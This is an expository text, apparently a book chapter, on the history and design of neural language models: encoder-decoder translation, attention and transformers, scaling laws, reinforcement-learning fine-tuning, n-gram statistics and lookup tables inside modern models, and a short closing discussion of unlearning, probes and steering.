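A recurrent language model can translate if its initial state represents the sentence to be translated. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used one LSTM, the *encoder*, to read an English sentence and a second, the *decoder*, to predict the French translation one word at a time. The encoder passed only its final state, a list of 8,000 numbers, to the decoder. Five such systems combined scored 34.8 BLEU, compared with 33.3 for a conventional system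 built from tables of phrases.

The distance between corresponding words still mattered. When Sutskever and colleagues reversed the order of the English input words, perplexity on the French fell from 5.8 to 4.7 and BLEU rose from 25.9 to 30.6. Reversal leaves the average distance between corresponding words unchanged, but it brings the first few English words close to the first few French ones. They think this gives training an easier starting point.

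Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that a single vector was a bottleneck for long sentences. Their encoder keeps one vector, hⱼ, for each source word. Before predicting word i of the translation, the decoder computes a weighted average of these vectors:

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

In *attention*, a small network scores how well each hⱼ matches the decoder's current state, and a softmax turns the scores into the weights αᵢⱼ. When translating *the man* as *l'homme*, the decoder can use both *the* and *man* to predict *l'*, since the French article depends on the noun.

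With the same training data, attention raised BLEU from 17.8 to 26.8, and the score no longer fell for sentences of 50 words or more. The version without attention began translating one long sentence correctly but mistranslated the ending, rendering *based on his status as a health care worker* as French for "depending on his state of health". Sutskever and colleagues, however, reported no trouble with long sentences even without attention, using a larger state and reversed input.

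### Attention without recurrence

A recurrent network must process words one at a time, so it makes poor use of graphics processors. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) therefore introduced the *transformer*, which drops the recurrence and lets every position in a text draw directly on the others.

Each layer multiplies the vector at every position by three tables of learned weights, which gives a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The query at one position is compared with the keys at all positions it may use, and the resulting weights determine how much of each value it receives:

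Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, one row per position. QKᵀ is the table of all dot products between queries and keys, and d is the number of entries in a key.

The word *bank* in *the river bank* might have the query (2, 0, 1, 1). Each key also has four numbers, so √d = 2.

| Word | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | e^score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
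| the | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |
| river | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| bank | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| Sum | | | | 11.107 | 1.000 |

Suppose also that two of the numbers in a word's vector measure its connection with water and with money, and that *bank* starts with 0.5 for each. In these two places, the value of *river* is (1, −1) and the values of *the* and *bank* are (0, 0). The weighted sum is then (0.67, −0.67). The layer adds this to the original vector for *bank*, which becomes (1.17, −0.17) and now clearly represents a river bank. If *savings* has the same key as *river* but the value (−1, 1), then *bank* in *the savings bank* becomes (−0.17, 1.17).

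Attention applies the same three weight tables at every position, so a network that has learned to connect *bank* with *river* one word back can also do so when *river* is fifty words back. It computes how much weight to give each word from the words themselves, whereas the 2003 network uses fixed weights for each position.

Dividing by √d keeps the softmax from becoming too extreme. If the entries of queries and keys vary independently with a variance of 1, a dot product of 64 entries has a standard deviation of 8. A score 8 higher than another gets nearly 3,000 times its weight, so almost all the attention would go to one word and the gradient would be tiny. Dividing by √64 = 8 reduces the standard deviation to 1.

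A language model must not use the word it is predicting. The transformer enforces this with a *mask*, which sets the attention scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so that their weights are zero. During training, the model can then process a text of 1,000 tokens in one pass, with a prediction and a correction at every position.

Three further parts complete the design:

- Each layer runs several attention computations, or *heads*, side by side, each with its own weights. The standard model had eight. With a single head it lost 0.9 BLEU, perhaps because one weighted average blurs together different kinds of information.
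- Attention by itself ignores word order, since a weighted sum is the same in any order. Vaswani and colleagues added a list of sine and cosine values to each token's vector to mark its position. Learned position vectors worked equally well.
- After attention, each position passes separately through a hidden layer of 2,048 units and back to 512 numbers. This part closely resembles the hidden layer of 2003, with max(0, x) in place of the tanh curve.

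The transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, two points more than the best earlier combination of models, after 3.5 days of training on eight graphics processors.

Direct access to every position makes an attention layer's computation grow with the square of the text's length. For a text of n tokens with vectors of d numbers, an attention layer needs roughly n²d operations and a recurrent layer nd². With 512 numbers per vector, attention needs about a fifth as many operations as recurrence for 100 tokens, but about twenty times as many for 10,000.

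### One vector for each occurrence of a word

In the example of *the river bank*, the embedding table still holds one vector for *bank*, which the layers above turn into a different vector in each sentence. Giving *bank* a separate vector for each sense, as Bengio and colleagues had considered, would require deciding how many senses it has. Computing vectors from context avoids that decision.

Recurrent networks produce context-dependent vectors too, and researchers first exploited them on a large scale that way. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, trained one LSTM language model to predict the next word and another to predict the previous word, each with two layers. Their method, ELMo, represents each occurrence of a word by a weighted sum

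γ(s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + s₂h₂)

where h₀ is a vector that depends only on the word's spelling, and h₁ and h₂ join the states of the two models at each layer. The system that uses the vectors learns the weights s and the scale γ for its own task. The lower layer was more useful for grammar and the upper layer for telling word senses apart.

Adding these vectors improved existing systems on all six tasks that Peters and colleagues tried. On questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the score rose from 81.1 to 85.8. Most of the benefit came from having context at all. On the validation questions, the system scored 80.8 without ELMo, 84.7 with only ELMo's top layer, and 85.2 with all its layers.

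In *the bank of the river*, the clue to the meaning of *bank* comes after it. ELMo's forward model cannot use that clue, and its backward model cannot use the words before *bank*, so ELMo combines the two sides only when it joins the models' states. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a transformer without the mask on later positions, which combines both sides in every layer. Such a network could simply copy the next word instead of predicting it, so BERT's training hides some of the words and the network has to fill them in. BERT set new records on eleven language tasks.

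BERT is trained to predict only 15% of the tokens in a text, while a left-to-right model predicts all of them. Like CBOW, BERT uses the words on both sides of the one it predicts, so it is not a language model in the usual sense. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) notes that left-to-right models do better at generating text. But in a left-to-right model, the vector for *bank* in *the bank of the river* never receives information from *river*, though the vectors at later positions can combine the two words.

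### What the transformer kept

A transformer language model still has the outline of the 2003 network.

| Part | 2003 network | Transformer language model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | One vector of up to 100 numbers per word | One vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers per token | Kept, enlarged |
| Word order | Place in the joined list | Position information added to the vectors or to attention | Replaced |
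| Mixing of positions | One weight table with a separate block for each position | Attention, with weights computed from the text | Replaced |
| Hidden layers | One | Dozens, each after an attention step | Kept, multiplied |
| Paths around layers | Optional direct connections to the output | *Residual connections*, which add each layer's input to its output | Added |
| Output | A score for every word, then softmax | A score for every token, then softmax | Kept |
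| Training objective | Log-probability of the next word | Log-probability of the next token | Kept |

Transformers also rescale the numbers at each layer to a standard range, a step called *layer normalisation*, which the 2003 network lacked.

In the output layer, Vaswani and colleagues replaced the separate weights with the embedding table, so a token's score is the dot product of its embedding with the final hidden vector. This design computes all the scores in one run, unlike the cycling architecture of 2000, which also used one vector per word for both input and output.

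Using the same table of word vectors for input and output removes a weakness of the original design, in which similar vectors help only with words in the context. The toy network's vectors were (0.6, 0.2) for *cat*, (0.5, 0.3) for *dog* and (−0.4, 0.5) for *slept*. If the output used the same vectors, a correction that moved the final hidden vector by (0.1, 0) would raise the scores of *cat* by 0.06 and *dog* by 0.05, and lower the score of *slept* by 0.04. Evidence that *cat* fits a context would therefore also count in favour of *dog*. Rare words benefit because a full softmax corrects every vector in the table at every training step, including those of words that do not occur.

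Sharing also saves memory. In the translation model, with about 37,000 tokens and 512 numbers per vector, a separate output table would have added 19 million parameters to the model's 65 million. In *Scaling Recurrent Neural Network Language Models*, Williams, Prasad and colleagues (2015) shared the weights of a recurrent network to help fit it into 10 megabytes on a mobile phone. In models with many billions of parameters, sharing saves a few per cent at most, and many of these models have separate tables.

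### Rebuilding the 2003 network

The transformer's success does not show how much of the progress came from attention and how much from larger networks and better training. Sun and Iyyer (2021) tested this in *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models* by applying modern methods to the 2003 design. They trained it on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with 103 million tokens and a vocabulary of 267,000 words. The table gives perplexities on the validation text.

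| Model | Parameters (millions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 32 | 216.0 |
| Original design, enlarged | 221 | 128.2 |
| Modernised, 1 layer | 123 | 52.8 |
| Modernised, 4 layers | 128 | 38.3 |
| Modernised, 16 layers | 148 | 31.7 |
| The same, without summaries of distant words | 146 | 41.9 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 148 | 25.0 |

The modernised network joins the vectors of the last 15 tokens, as in 2003, and passes them through a stack of layers with residual connections and layer normalisation. It also receives a few extra vectors that summarise the text before the window using learned weighted averages. The original design had no such summaries, so the fairest figure for a modernised NPLM is the perplexity of 41.9 it reaches without them. That version still closes about three quarters of the gap between the 2003 model and the transformer, measured in bits per word.

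Size alone would not have been enough, as the second row shows. Training methods also made a large difference. The 16-layer network's perplexity was 660 without residual connections, and 418.5 when trained with the simple gradient steps of 2003 instead of Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each parameter. With the methods of 2003, Bengio and colleagues could hardly have trained a network this deep, even on modern computers.

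Sun and Iyyer then varied the context from 3 to 50 tokens, without the summaries. The NPLM beat a transformer of the same size when the context was shorter than about 20 tokens. The NPLM's perplexity fell from 87 with three tokens to about 40 and then levelled off, while the transformer's kept falling. Separate weights for each position therefore seem to help at short range, where the exact arrangement of words matters most.

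LAMBADA tests whether a model can use distant context to predict the last word of passages from novels. People can guess the word if they read the whole passage, but not from the last sentence alone. The transformer got 30.6% of these words right, while the modernised NPLM, which summarises distant words by averaging them, got 0.4%. On a control set that does not require long context, the scores were 35.8% and 30.5%, so the NPLM's failure is specific to distant information. Its averages can convey a passage's topic but not details such as which character has just entered the room.

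This failure barely affects perplexity, because words that depend on distant context are too rare to change the average much. On ordinary text from the same novels, the NPLM had a perplexity of 44.5 and the transformer 41.8, a difference of 0.09 bits per word.

Sun and Iyyer also combined the designs by replacing only the transformer's first attention layer with the NPLM's joined vectors, which lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 from 25.0 to 24.1. Restricting the first attention layer to the previous five tokens did just as well, so the benefit seems to come from the focus on nearby words. Some recent models build in this focus with n-gram embeddings, vectors they look up by short token sequences.

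### From next-word prediction to general-purpose models

In 2018 OpenAI trained GPT, a transformer with 117 million parameters, to predict the next token in about 7,000 books. It then trained the same network further on labelled examples of particular tasks, such as answering questions. ELMo had supplied vectors to separately designed systems, whereas GPT performed each task itself with only a small layer added.

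GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and often needed no further training. Given a few English words with their French translations and then another English word, it would usually produce the right translation, because that is how such a text is likely to continue. On LAMBADA it got 76% of the last words right without any examples.

OpenAI had reason to expect that a larger model would do better. Williams and colleagues had already found a regular pattern in 2015. On the billion-word benchmark, each doubling of the hidden units of a recurrent network, from 128 to 4,096, lowered its perplexity in a mixture with Kneser-Ney by 6 to 8%. A five-word counting model, by contrast, seemed unlikely to get below a perplexity of about 73 on their main test, however much text it had, while their largest network reached 57.5. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured such *scaling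 laws* for transformers over a much wider range. When neither training text nor computation was the limit, the loss followed

loss ∝ N^(−0.076)

where N is the number of parameters outside the embedding table. Ten times as many parameters multiply the loss by 0.84. A loss of 3 nats per token would fall to 2.52, and perplexity from 20 to 12. Similar laws held for the amount of text and of computation.

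Such a law cannot hold forever, because no model's loss can fall below the entropy of the text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with a constant for this minimum, which they estimated at about 1.7 nats per token for their data. They also concluded that developers had been making models too large for the amount of training text. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens outperformed one with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, using about the same amount of computation. These laws predict a model's average loss but not whether it can do a particular task.

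A model trained only to predict text continues a question in any way that people might, including with more questions. Developers therefore train it further, in two main ways. In *instruction training*, people write good responses to requests, and the model learns to predict the tokens of those responses with the same loss as before. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own responses and a score determines the correction. For one response, the basic update follows the gradient of

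advantage × Σ log P(token | the tokens before it)

where the advantage is the response's score minus the average score. Suppose the toy network writes *slept* after *the cat*. In ordinary training, the error on *slept* was 0.741. With an advantage of 0.5 it is 0.37, and with an advantage of −0.5 it is −0.37, which makes *slept* less likely next time. The network and its softmax are unchanged, but the probabilities now reflect what earns a high score as well as what people tend to write.

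In 2022 OpenAI used both methods on GPT-3. The scores came from a second model trained on human rankings of responses. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version trained this way to those of the original, which had 175 billion parameters. Since 2024, developers have also heavily used scores from programs that check, for example, whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests.

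Jurafsky and Martin's 2026 textbook still presents next-token prediction as the foundation. To write a response, a model computes a softmax over its vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the context and repeats.

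## N-gram statistics and n-gram tables in today's models

A transformer often picks the same token that a table of n-gram counts would. Researchers use such counts to describe a transformer's predictions, and they also average the transformer's predictions with those from the counts to get better ones. Developers have begun to build tables indexed by n-grams into transformers, but these tables hold learned vectors instead of counts.

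### How far n-gram rules match a transformer

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on 480 million tokens of simple children's stories and compared its predictions with those of rules computed from counts in the same stories. Each rule uses up to seven preceding tokens and can keep each token, drop it or allow any token in its place, which gives 378 rules.

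The last option helps with contexts that the training text lacks. For example, *read the book* doesn't appear in the toy corpus of three sentences about *John*, *She* and *Mary*. Ordinary back-off shortens this context to *book*, and *by* follows *book* half the time. A rule that allows any word in the middle matches *read a book* and gives *by* a probability of 1.

For each prediction on new stories, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities came closest to the transformer's. The table gives the share of predictions in which that rule and the transformer had the same most likely next token.

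| Rules to choose from | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Back-off from seven tokens, with no choice | 56.7% |
| Keep only the last one to seven tokens | 65.6% |
| Also drop tokens in between | 71.1% |
| Also accept any token in a position | 78.0% |

A different measure of closeness raised the last figure to 79%. The figure was 68% for a larger transformer trained on Wikipedia. These high figures depend on choosing the rule after seeing the transformer's prediction, and with hundreds of rules, some will match by chance. Only the first row measures predictions that someone could have made in advance. Nguyen therefore calls the rules descriptions of the transformer's behaviour, not explanations of it.

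Nguyen also trained five copies of the model on the same stories in different orders. Some rule usually fitted the probabilities well where the copies nearly agreed, even if the context was rare in the training text, but the rules tended to fit badly where the copies disagreed.

The best-fitting rules get longer as training goes on. The transformer's predictions first moved towards the rules with up to four tokens of context and later away from them, but they kept moving towards the rules with six or seven. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found the same progression in 1,418 saved states of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models' log-probabilities correlated best with single-word frequencies early in training, then with those of bigrams and progressively longer sequences,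 up to five words. Mamba and RWKV, which don't use the transformer's attention, went through the same phases, so the cause is probably the text and the training objective.

A word's frequency, its n-gram probability, and the similarity between its vector and the average vector of its context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities. This is weaker evidence that the models use n-gram statistics than it sounds, because any two good predictors of the same text agree on most words, and the few words that depend on distant context barely affect an average, as the LAMBADA results showed. Michaelov and colleagues cite more direct evidence from studies that found units inside transformers that respond to particular n-grams and circuits that compute bigram predictions.

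*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) offers a reason for the phases in a simplified task, where a transformer estimates n-gram probabilities from the text in its context window. Once the network has learned the shorter n-grams, the gradient is almost zero, so training slows before the network learns longer ones. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) found that transformers trained on an artificial grammar learned the most abstract, global patterns first and local dependencies later. This seems to be the opposite order, but the two findings may be compatible, because a word's overall frequency is a global pattern and each longer n-gram is a more specific one.

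Nguyen's comparison also offers a way to detect overfitting without setting aside validation text. A transformer with 1.4 billion parameters began to overfit when it was trained for ten passes through the stories. Its loss on the full training text kept falling, but its loss when given only the last few tokens of context started to rise, even on the training text. Apparently the network was memorising long passages at the expense of what it had learned about short ones. A developer could stop training when the short-context loss starts to rise.

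### Counting sequences of any length

N-gram models traditionally stop at about five words because the tables grow so fast. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, removed the limit with a different back-off rule:

P(w | context) = c(s w) / c(s)

where s is the longest ending of the context that occurs anywhere in the training text. For the context *Cher read a* in the toy corpus, s is *read a*, which occurs twice. *Book* and *different* therefore get 1/2 each, and every other word gets zero. All candidates share one context, so the probabilities add up to one without the discounting that classical back-off needs.

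Instead of a table of n-grams, the program stores the text and a *suffix array*, a list of all positions in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. In the toy corpus, *read a book by Cher* comes just before *read a different book*, and *read Moby Dick* comes after both. All occurrences of a sequence are next to each other, so the program counts them by finding the first and the last. For 1.4 trillion tokens, one machine built the array in about two days, the index took up 10 terabytes, and a count took less than 20 milliseconds on average. Liu, Min and colleagues indexed 5 trillion tokens in all, which contain at least 2 quadrillion different sequences, 4,000 times as many as Heafield's Kneser-Ney model contains.

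They tested the rule using 360 billion tokens from the Pile, a large mixed corpus, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. The rule gave the correct next token a probability above 1/2 in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a five-token model. It typically used six tokens of context, and when it found a match of 15 or more tokens, it was right over 75% of the time. It was good at finishing long words, set phrases and names, such as *Trinity College* after *Tr*, but poor at facts, such as which name comes next.

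The rule gives many tokens zero probability, so its perplexity would be infinite if it were used alone. Liu, Min and colleagues therefore averaged its probabilities with those of neural models, giving the counts more weight when the text contained only one continuation. The table gives perplexities on the Pile's test text. The GPT and Llama models split text into different tokens, so perplexities are comparable only among the GPT models or among the Llama models.

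| Neural model | Alone | With counts from the Pile | With counts from 1.8 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion parameters | 14.61 | 9.93 | |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 8.61 | 7.36 | |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | 5.43 | 4.76 | 4.42 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 4.65 | 4.20 | 3.95 |

With the larger counts, the 13-billion-parameter model did better than the 70-billion-parameter model on its own. Part of the benefit comes from access to more text. GPT-2, which was not trained on the Pile, gained the most. But GPT-Neo, which was trained on it, also improved, so the counts must also preserve exact phrases that the network did not store. The largest gain came on a collection of company emails, where perplexity fell from 15.71 to 4.85 for a model trained only on public-domain text, probably partly because emails often quote earlier emails.

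The mixture's lower perplexity did not mean that it generated better text. In preliminary trials it sometimes produced an irrelevant token and then went off topic. When the indexed text contains only one continuation, the rule gives that continuation all the probability, and this prediction is wrong a quarter of the time. Such errors have little effect on the average over a test text, but in generation each one becomes part of the context for everything after it.

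The index has proved more useful for searching training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) connects it to the open OLMo models, whose training text is public. It finds every stretch of a model's response that occurs word for word in 4.6 trillion training tokens, and shows the documents that contain the longest and most unusual ones. Tracing a response of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds. A user can see, for instance, which web pages contain a sentence about the Space Needle that the model has just produced. A match does not prove that the model learned the sentence from that page, and Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the response or as evidence that supports it.

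In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a compressed index, borrowed from genetics, that is 44% of the size of the text instead of several times its size. They indexed 46 terabytes of web text and searched it for questions from 24 standard language-model tests. For twelve of the tests, a notable share of the questions appeared in the text, up to 40% for the reading test SQuAD, and most of these questions appeared with their answers. A model trained on those pages could score well by recalling the answers.

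### Engram, step by step

In a transformer, the meaning of a fixed phrase takes several layers to assemble. One earlier study that Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, reproduce followed the phrase *Diana, Princess of Wales* through a model. At the word *Wales*, the first layers represented only the country, the next ones a royal title, and the sixth the person. Cheng and colleagues, who work at the Chinese company DeepSeek and at Peking University, thought that a table could supply such phrases directly. Their module, Engram, does the following at each position:

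1. It merges variants of a token, such as *Apple* and *apple*, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 by 23%.
2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, and converts each of these n-grams into eight row numbers.
3. It fetches a learned vector from each of the 16 rows and joins them into one list, e.
4. It computes a gate between 0 and 1 that measures how well e fits the current context.
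5. It multiplies the fetched information by the gate, mixes it slightly with that of nearby positions, and adds the result to the transformer's hidden vector.

The row numbers come from a *hash*, a fixed formula that turns any n-gram into a number within the size of the table. With 128,000 tokens there are 16 billion possible pairs, far more than the table has rows, so different n-grams sometimes get the same row, which is called a *hash collision*. In a small example, the words *the*, *cat*, *dog*, *slept* and *barked* are numbered from 1 to 5. The hash adds the number of the last word to six times the number of the word before it, divides the sum by the number of rows and keeps the remainder. *The dog* gives 3 + 6 × 1 = 9 and *barked the* gives 1 + 6 × 5 = 31. In a table with 11 rows, both leave a remainder of 9, so they share a vector. In a second table with 7 rows, the remainders are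 2 and 3, so they have separate vectors. Using eight tables for each n-gram length makes it unlikely that two n-grams collide in all of them.

The gate works like attention, but with a single candidate. One table of weights turns e into a key, k, and another turns it into a value, v. With h for the hidden vector and d for its length,

gate = σ(h · k / √d)

The program first rescales h and k to a standard size. If each has four numbers and they point the same way, their product is 4 and the gate is σ(2) = 0.88. If they point in opposite directions, the gate is 0.12. The gate can therefore suppress a vector that belongs to the wrong sense of a phrase, or to another n-gram in the same row. In the trained model, it opened most at the ends of phrases such as *Alexander the Great* and *By the way*.

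The gate needs some context. In a test with a 12-layer model, a single Engram module did best at the second layer, after one round of attention, and did worse the later it was placed. Splitting the same table between the second and sixth layers worked slightly better than using a single module.

### The comparison at equal size

Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with the *mixture of experts*, the usual way to add parameters without much extra computation. Each layer of such a model has many small networks, or experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The rest take up memory but require no computation for that token. An n-gram table is similar, because each token uses only a few rows.

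One experiment moved spare parameters from experts to the n-gram table while keeping the model's total size and computation per token fixed. The loss was lowest with about 20 to 25% of these parameters in the table. In models with about 10 billion parameters, it fell from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109. The models did about as well as with experts alone even with 60% in the table, but they got worse with more than that, since a table cannot replace computation.

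The difference in loss lowers perplexity by only 1.4%, but benchmark scores rose more clearly in larger models. Cheng and colleagues trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 72 experts per layer, and the other had 55 and an n-gram table with 5.7 billion parameters. The model with the table scored 60.4 on MMLU, which tests knowledge in many subjects, compared with 57.4 for the model without it. Their summary gives the gain as 3.4 points, but that is the figure for MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the test. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the model with the table scored 55.9 and the other scored 50.9.

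Surprisingly, the table of phrases helps most with reasoning. Cheng and colleagues argue that it frees the early layers for other work. The hidden vectors in the Engram model's fifth layer most resembled those in about the twelfth layer of the other model. Attention also seems to have had more capacity left for distant text. On a test that hides several facts in a long document, the Engram model scored 97.0% and the other model 84.2%, even at equal loss.

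With the table switched off, the finished model kept only 29 to 44% of its scores on factual questions but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension. This suggests that the table holds much of the model's factual knowledge. But the network had never run without the table in training, so part of the drop may come from the disruption of removing it.

The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so a computer can fetch the vectors while the first layer is still running. Cheng and colleagues stored a table with 100 billion parameters in ordinary memory instead of the graphics processor's scarce memory, and the model slowed by at most 2.8%.

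### Larger tables and their limits

The delivery company Meituan devoted an even larger share of a model to n-grams. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*, describe LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 68.5 billion parameters, more than 30 billion of them in embeddings. The model has no gate and averages the n-gram vectors with the token's own vector before the first layer. At first this worked poorly because the first attention layer's output was about ten times as large as the embeddings, which left them with little influence. Increasing the magnitude of the embeddings lowered the loss by 0.02.

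Liu, Zhang and colleagues advise adding n-gram embeddings only once a model already has many experts, and giving them no more than half of all parameters. Half is the break-even point, above which more experts would have been better, rather than the best share. They also found that collisions between token pairs rise sharply when the number of rows is close to a multiple of the vocabulary size. The arithmetic of the hash explains why. In the small example, a table with 12 rows, twice the multiplier of six, would retain only whether the first word's number is odd or even, so *the cat*, *dog cat* and *barked cat* would all share a row.

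The Qwen team at Alibaba tested how far enlarging n-gram tables keeps improving a model. Their Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, described in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), has 125 billion parameters and another 51 billion in n-gram tables outside the graphics processor. In smaller trial models, the team enlarged the table while keeping the experts fixed. The following results give the table's size relative to the ordinary vocabulary of 250,000 tokens and include scores on C-Eval, a Chinese knowledge test.

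| Size of n-gram table | Loss | MMLU | BBH | Mathematics | C-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.585 | 62.8 | 53.4 | 32.5 | 66.9 |
| 20 times | 1.553 | 64.1 | 57.1 | 37.4 | 71.8 |
| 50 times | 1.541 | 64.7 | 57.6 | 37.3 | 72.1 |
| 100 times | 1.534 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 37.0 | 73.8 |
| 200 times | 1.526 | 64.9 | 56.2 | 35.3 | 74.9 |

The loss fell each time the table grew, but most test scores stopped improving at 20 to 50 times, and mathematics scores then fell. Only scores on the Chinese tests kept rising. Most scores probably stalled because a larger table mainly improves predictions within increasingly rare phrases, which count towards the loss but rarely affect whether an answer is right.

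The Qwen team also repeated the comparison at a fixed total size. The loss was again lowest with about a quarter of the parameters in the table, but benchmark scores showed no clear improvement over experts alone, unlike in Engram's case. Merging variants of a token, which had mattered much in Engram, made no consistent difference either. Longer training may explain these differences. The Qwen team used 300 training tokens per active parameter, compared with about 70 for Cheng and colleagues, and with more training a network may learn the common phrases without a table. There is strong evidence that n-gram tables lower the loss, but only mixed evidence that they make a model more capable than the same number of parameters in experts would.

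### Learned entries and unseen n-grams

These tables bring back the n-gram as a lookup key, but they don't store counts. Each row in Engram is a vector, like the word vectors of 2003, trained to help the layers above it. The probabilities still come from the softmax at the end.

A table keyed by n-grams shares one weakness of counting, because it doesn't apply what it learns about one n-gram to similar ones. Training updates a row only when an n-gram that maps to it occurs, so what the table learns about *the cat* from *the cat slept* doesn't help with *the dog*. Rare n-grams get few updates, and an unseen n-gram gets whatever vector other n-grams have left in its rows. In LongCat's tests, n-grams longer than two tokens soon filled almost every row, so that vector will usually have been trained for something unrelated.

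Bengio and colleagues warned of this in 2000. They wrote that a model with a separate vector for each context would have far more capacity but would not generalise naturally between different uses of a word. In the same passage, they suggested exploring short word sequences as units. Current designs reduce this problem by keeping the ordinary token vectors, which still relate *cat* to *dog*. Engram's gate can also suppress a vector that doesn't fit the context.

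Zhou, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Tensorizing Engram*, tried to remove the weakness itself. Their TN-gram has no row for an n-gram. It keeps one table of word vectors for each position and multiplies the vectors entry by entry:

vector(the cat) = A₁(the) × A₂(cat)

If A₁(the) is (1, 2), A₂(cat) is (0.5, 1) and A₂(dog) is (0.6, 0.9), then *the cat* gets (0.5, 2) and *the dog* gets (0.6, 1.8). The second vector is close to the first even if *the dog* never occurs in training, because the factors for *the* and *dog* are learned from other pairs. N-grams of different lengths also share factors. For *New York City*, the program multiplies three factors, and for *York City* it replaces the first with a learned vector that stands for a missing word. There are no hash collisions, in which two n-grams share a row by accident.

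The method also saves space. With 30,000 tokens and 4,096 numbers per vector, a full table of pairs would need 3.7 trillion parameters. With factors of 1,200 numbers, TN-gram needs about 77 million. In an 18-layer model, TN-gram added 48 million parameters and Engram 60 million, and they reached practically the same loss, 1.071 and 1.070 bits per byte of text, compared with 1.086 for the plain transformer. These losses are averages over all text, so they do not show how much of the benefit came from unseen n-grams. The models were also tiny by current standards. Sharing factors may make it harder to represent phrases whose meaning differs from that of their parts, which are the phrases that benefit most from a separate row. For example, the vector for *hot dog* has to come from the same factors as *hot soup* and *old dog*.

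Qu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *NGM*, replaced learned n-gram entries with an average of the last few tokens' existing vectors in an already trained model. They added this average to some of the model's layers, in proportion to its cosine with the hidden vector and only where the cosine was positive. Without further training, this raised average scores on ten benchmarks by 1.0 to 1.7 points in six models. An average of token vectors cannot store a fact about a phrase and, as in CBOW, it ignores word order. Some of the benefit of n-gram modules may therefore come from giving later layers the vectors of nearby words again, which would fit Sun and Iyyer's finding that a transformer improves when its first layer concentrates on nearby words.

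## What the design means for AI safety

An n-gram model is easy to inspect and correct. In the toy corpus about *John*, *She* and *Mary*, *different* gets a probability of 1/2 after *a* because of one sentence, *Mary read a different book*. Anyone can find that sentence, subtract its counts and get exactly the model that the other two sentences would have produced. In the toy neural network, by contrast, one training step on *the cat slept* changed most of the numbers, and every later step would have built on those changes. To remove that sentence's effect exactly, a developer would have to retrain the network without it.

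Developers would like to delete some kinds of knowledge from their models, such as how to attack computer systems. *Unlearning* methods train a finished model to do badly on that subject. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked inside models trained this way and found that most of the methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

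### Looking for directions

Unlike an n-gram model, a neural network has no table of counts to inspect, but directions in its vector space may still be interpretable. For example, king − man + woman gives a vector close to queen, which suggested that the difference between male and female words is roughly one fixed direction. The *linear representation hypothesis* extends this idea to the hidden vectors of large models and to concepts such as sentiment or truthfulness.

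A common way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. Suppose the hidden vectors of angry reviews average (2, 1) and those of friendly reviews average (−1, 1). The difference, (3, 0), is a candidate direction for anger. A *probe* multiplies the hidden vector of a new text by this direction to measure how angry the text is. *Steering* adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden vector while the model writes, which should make the output angrier.

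Both uses have worked in some cases. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers strengthened it, the model wrote about the bridge. The survey also describes a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. Probes for black and white pieces in its hidden vectors were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. So the network did encode the board along directions, but the researchers first had to guess which distinction it used.

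Other concepts do not fit on a line. Several models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which makes sense because Monday follows Sunday, and some place numbers on a spiral when they add. A 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues found directions for relations whose words often occur together, such as country and capital, but none for rarer pairings such as company and chief executive. This is expected, given the link between word vectors and counts. Even the original evidence depends on the test, as GloVe scored 75% on one set of analogy questions but below 30% on a larger and more varied set.

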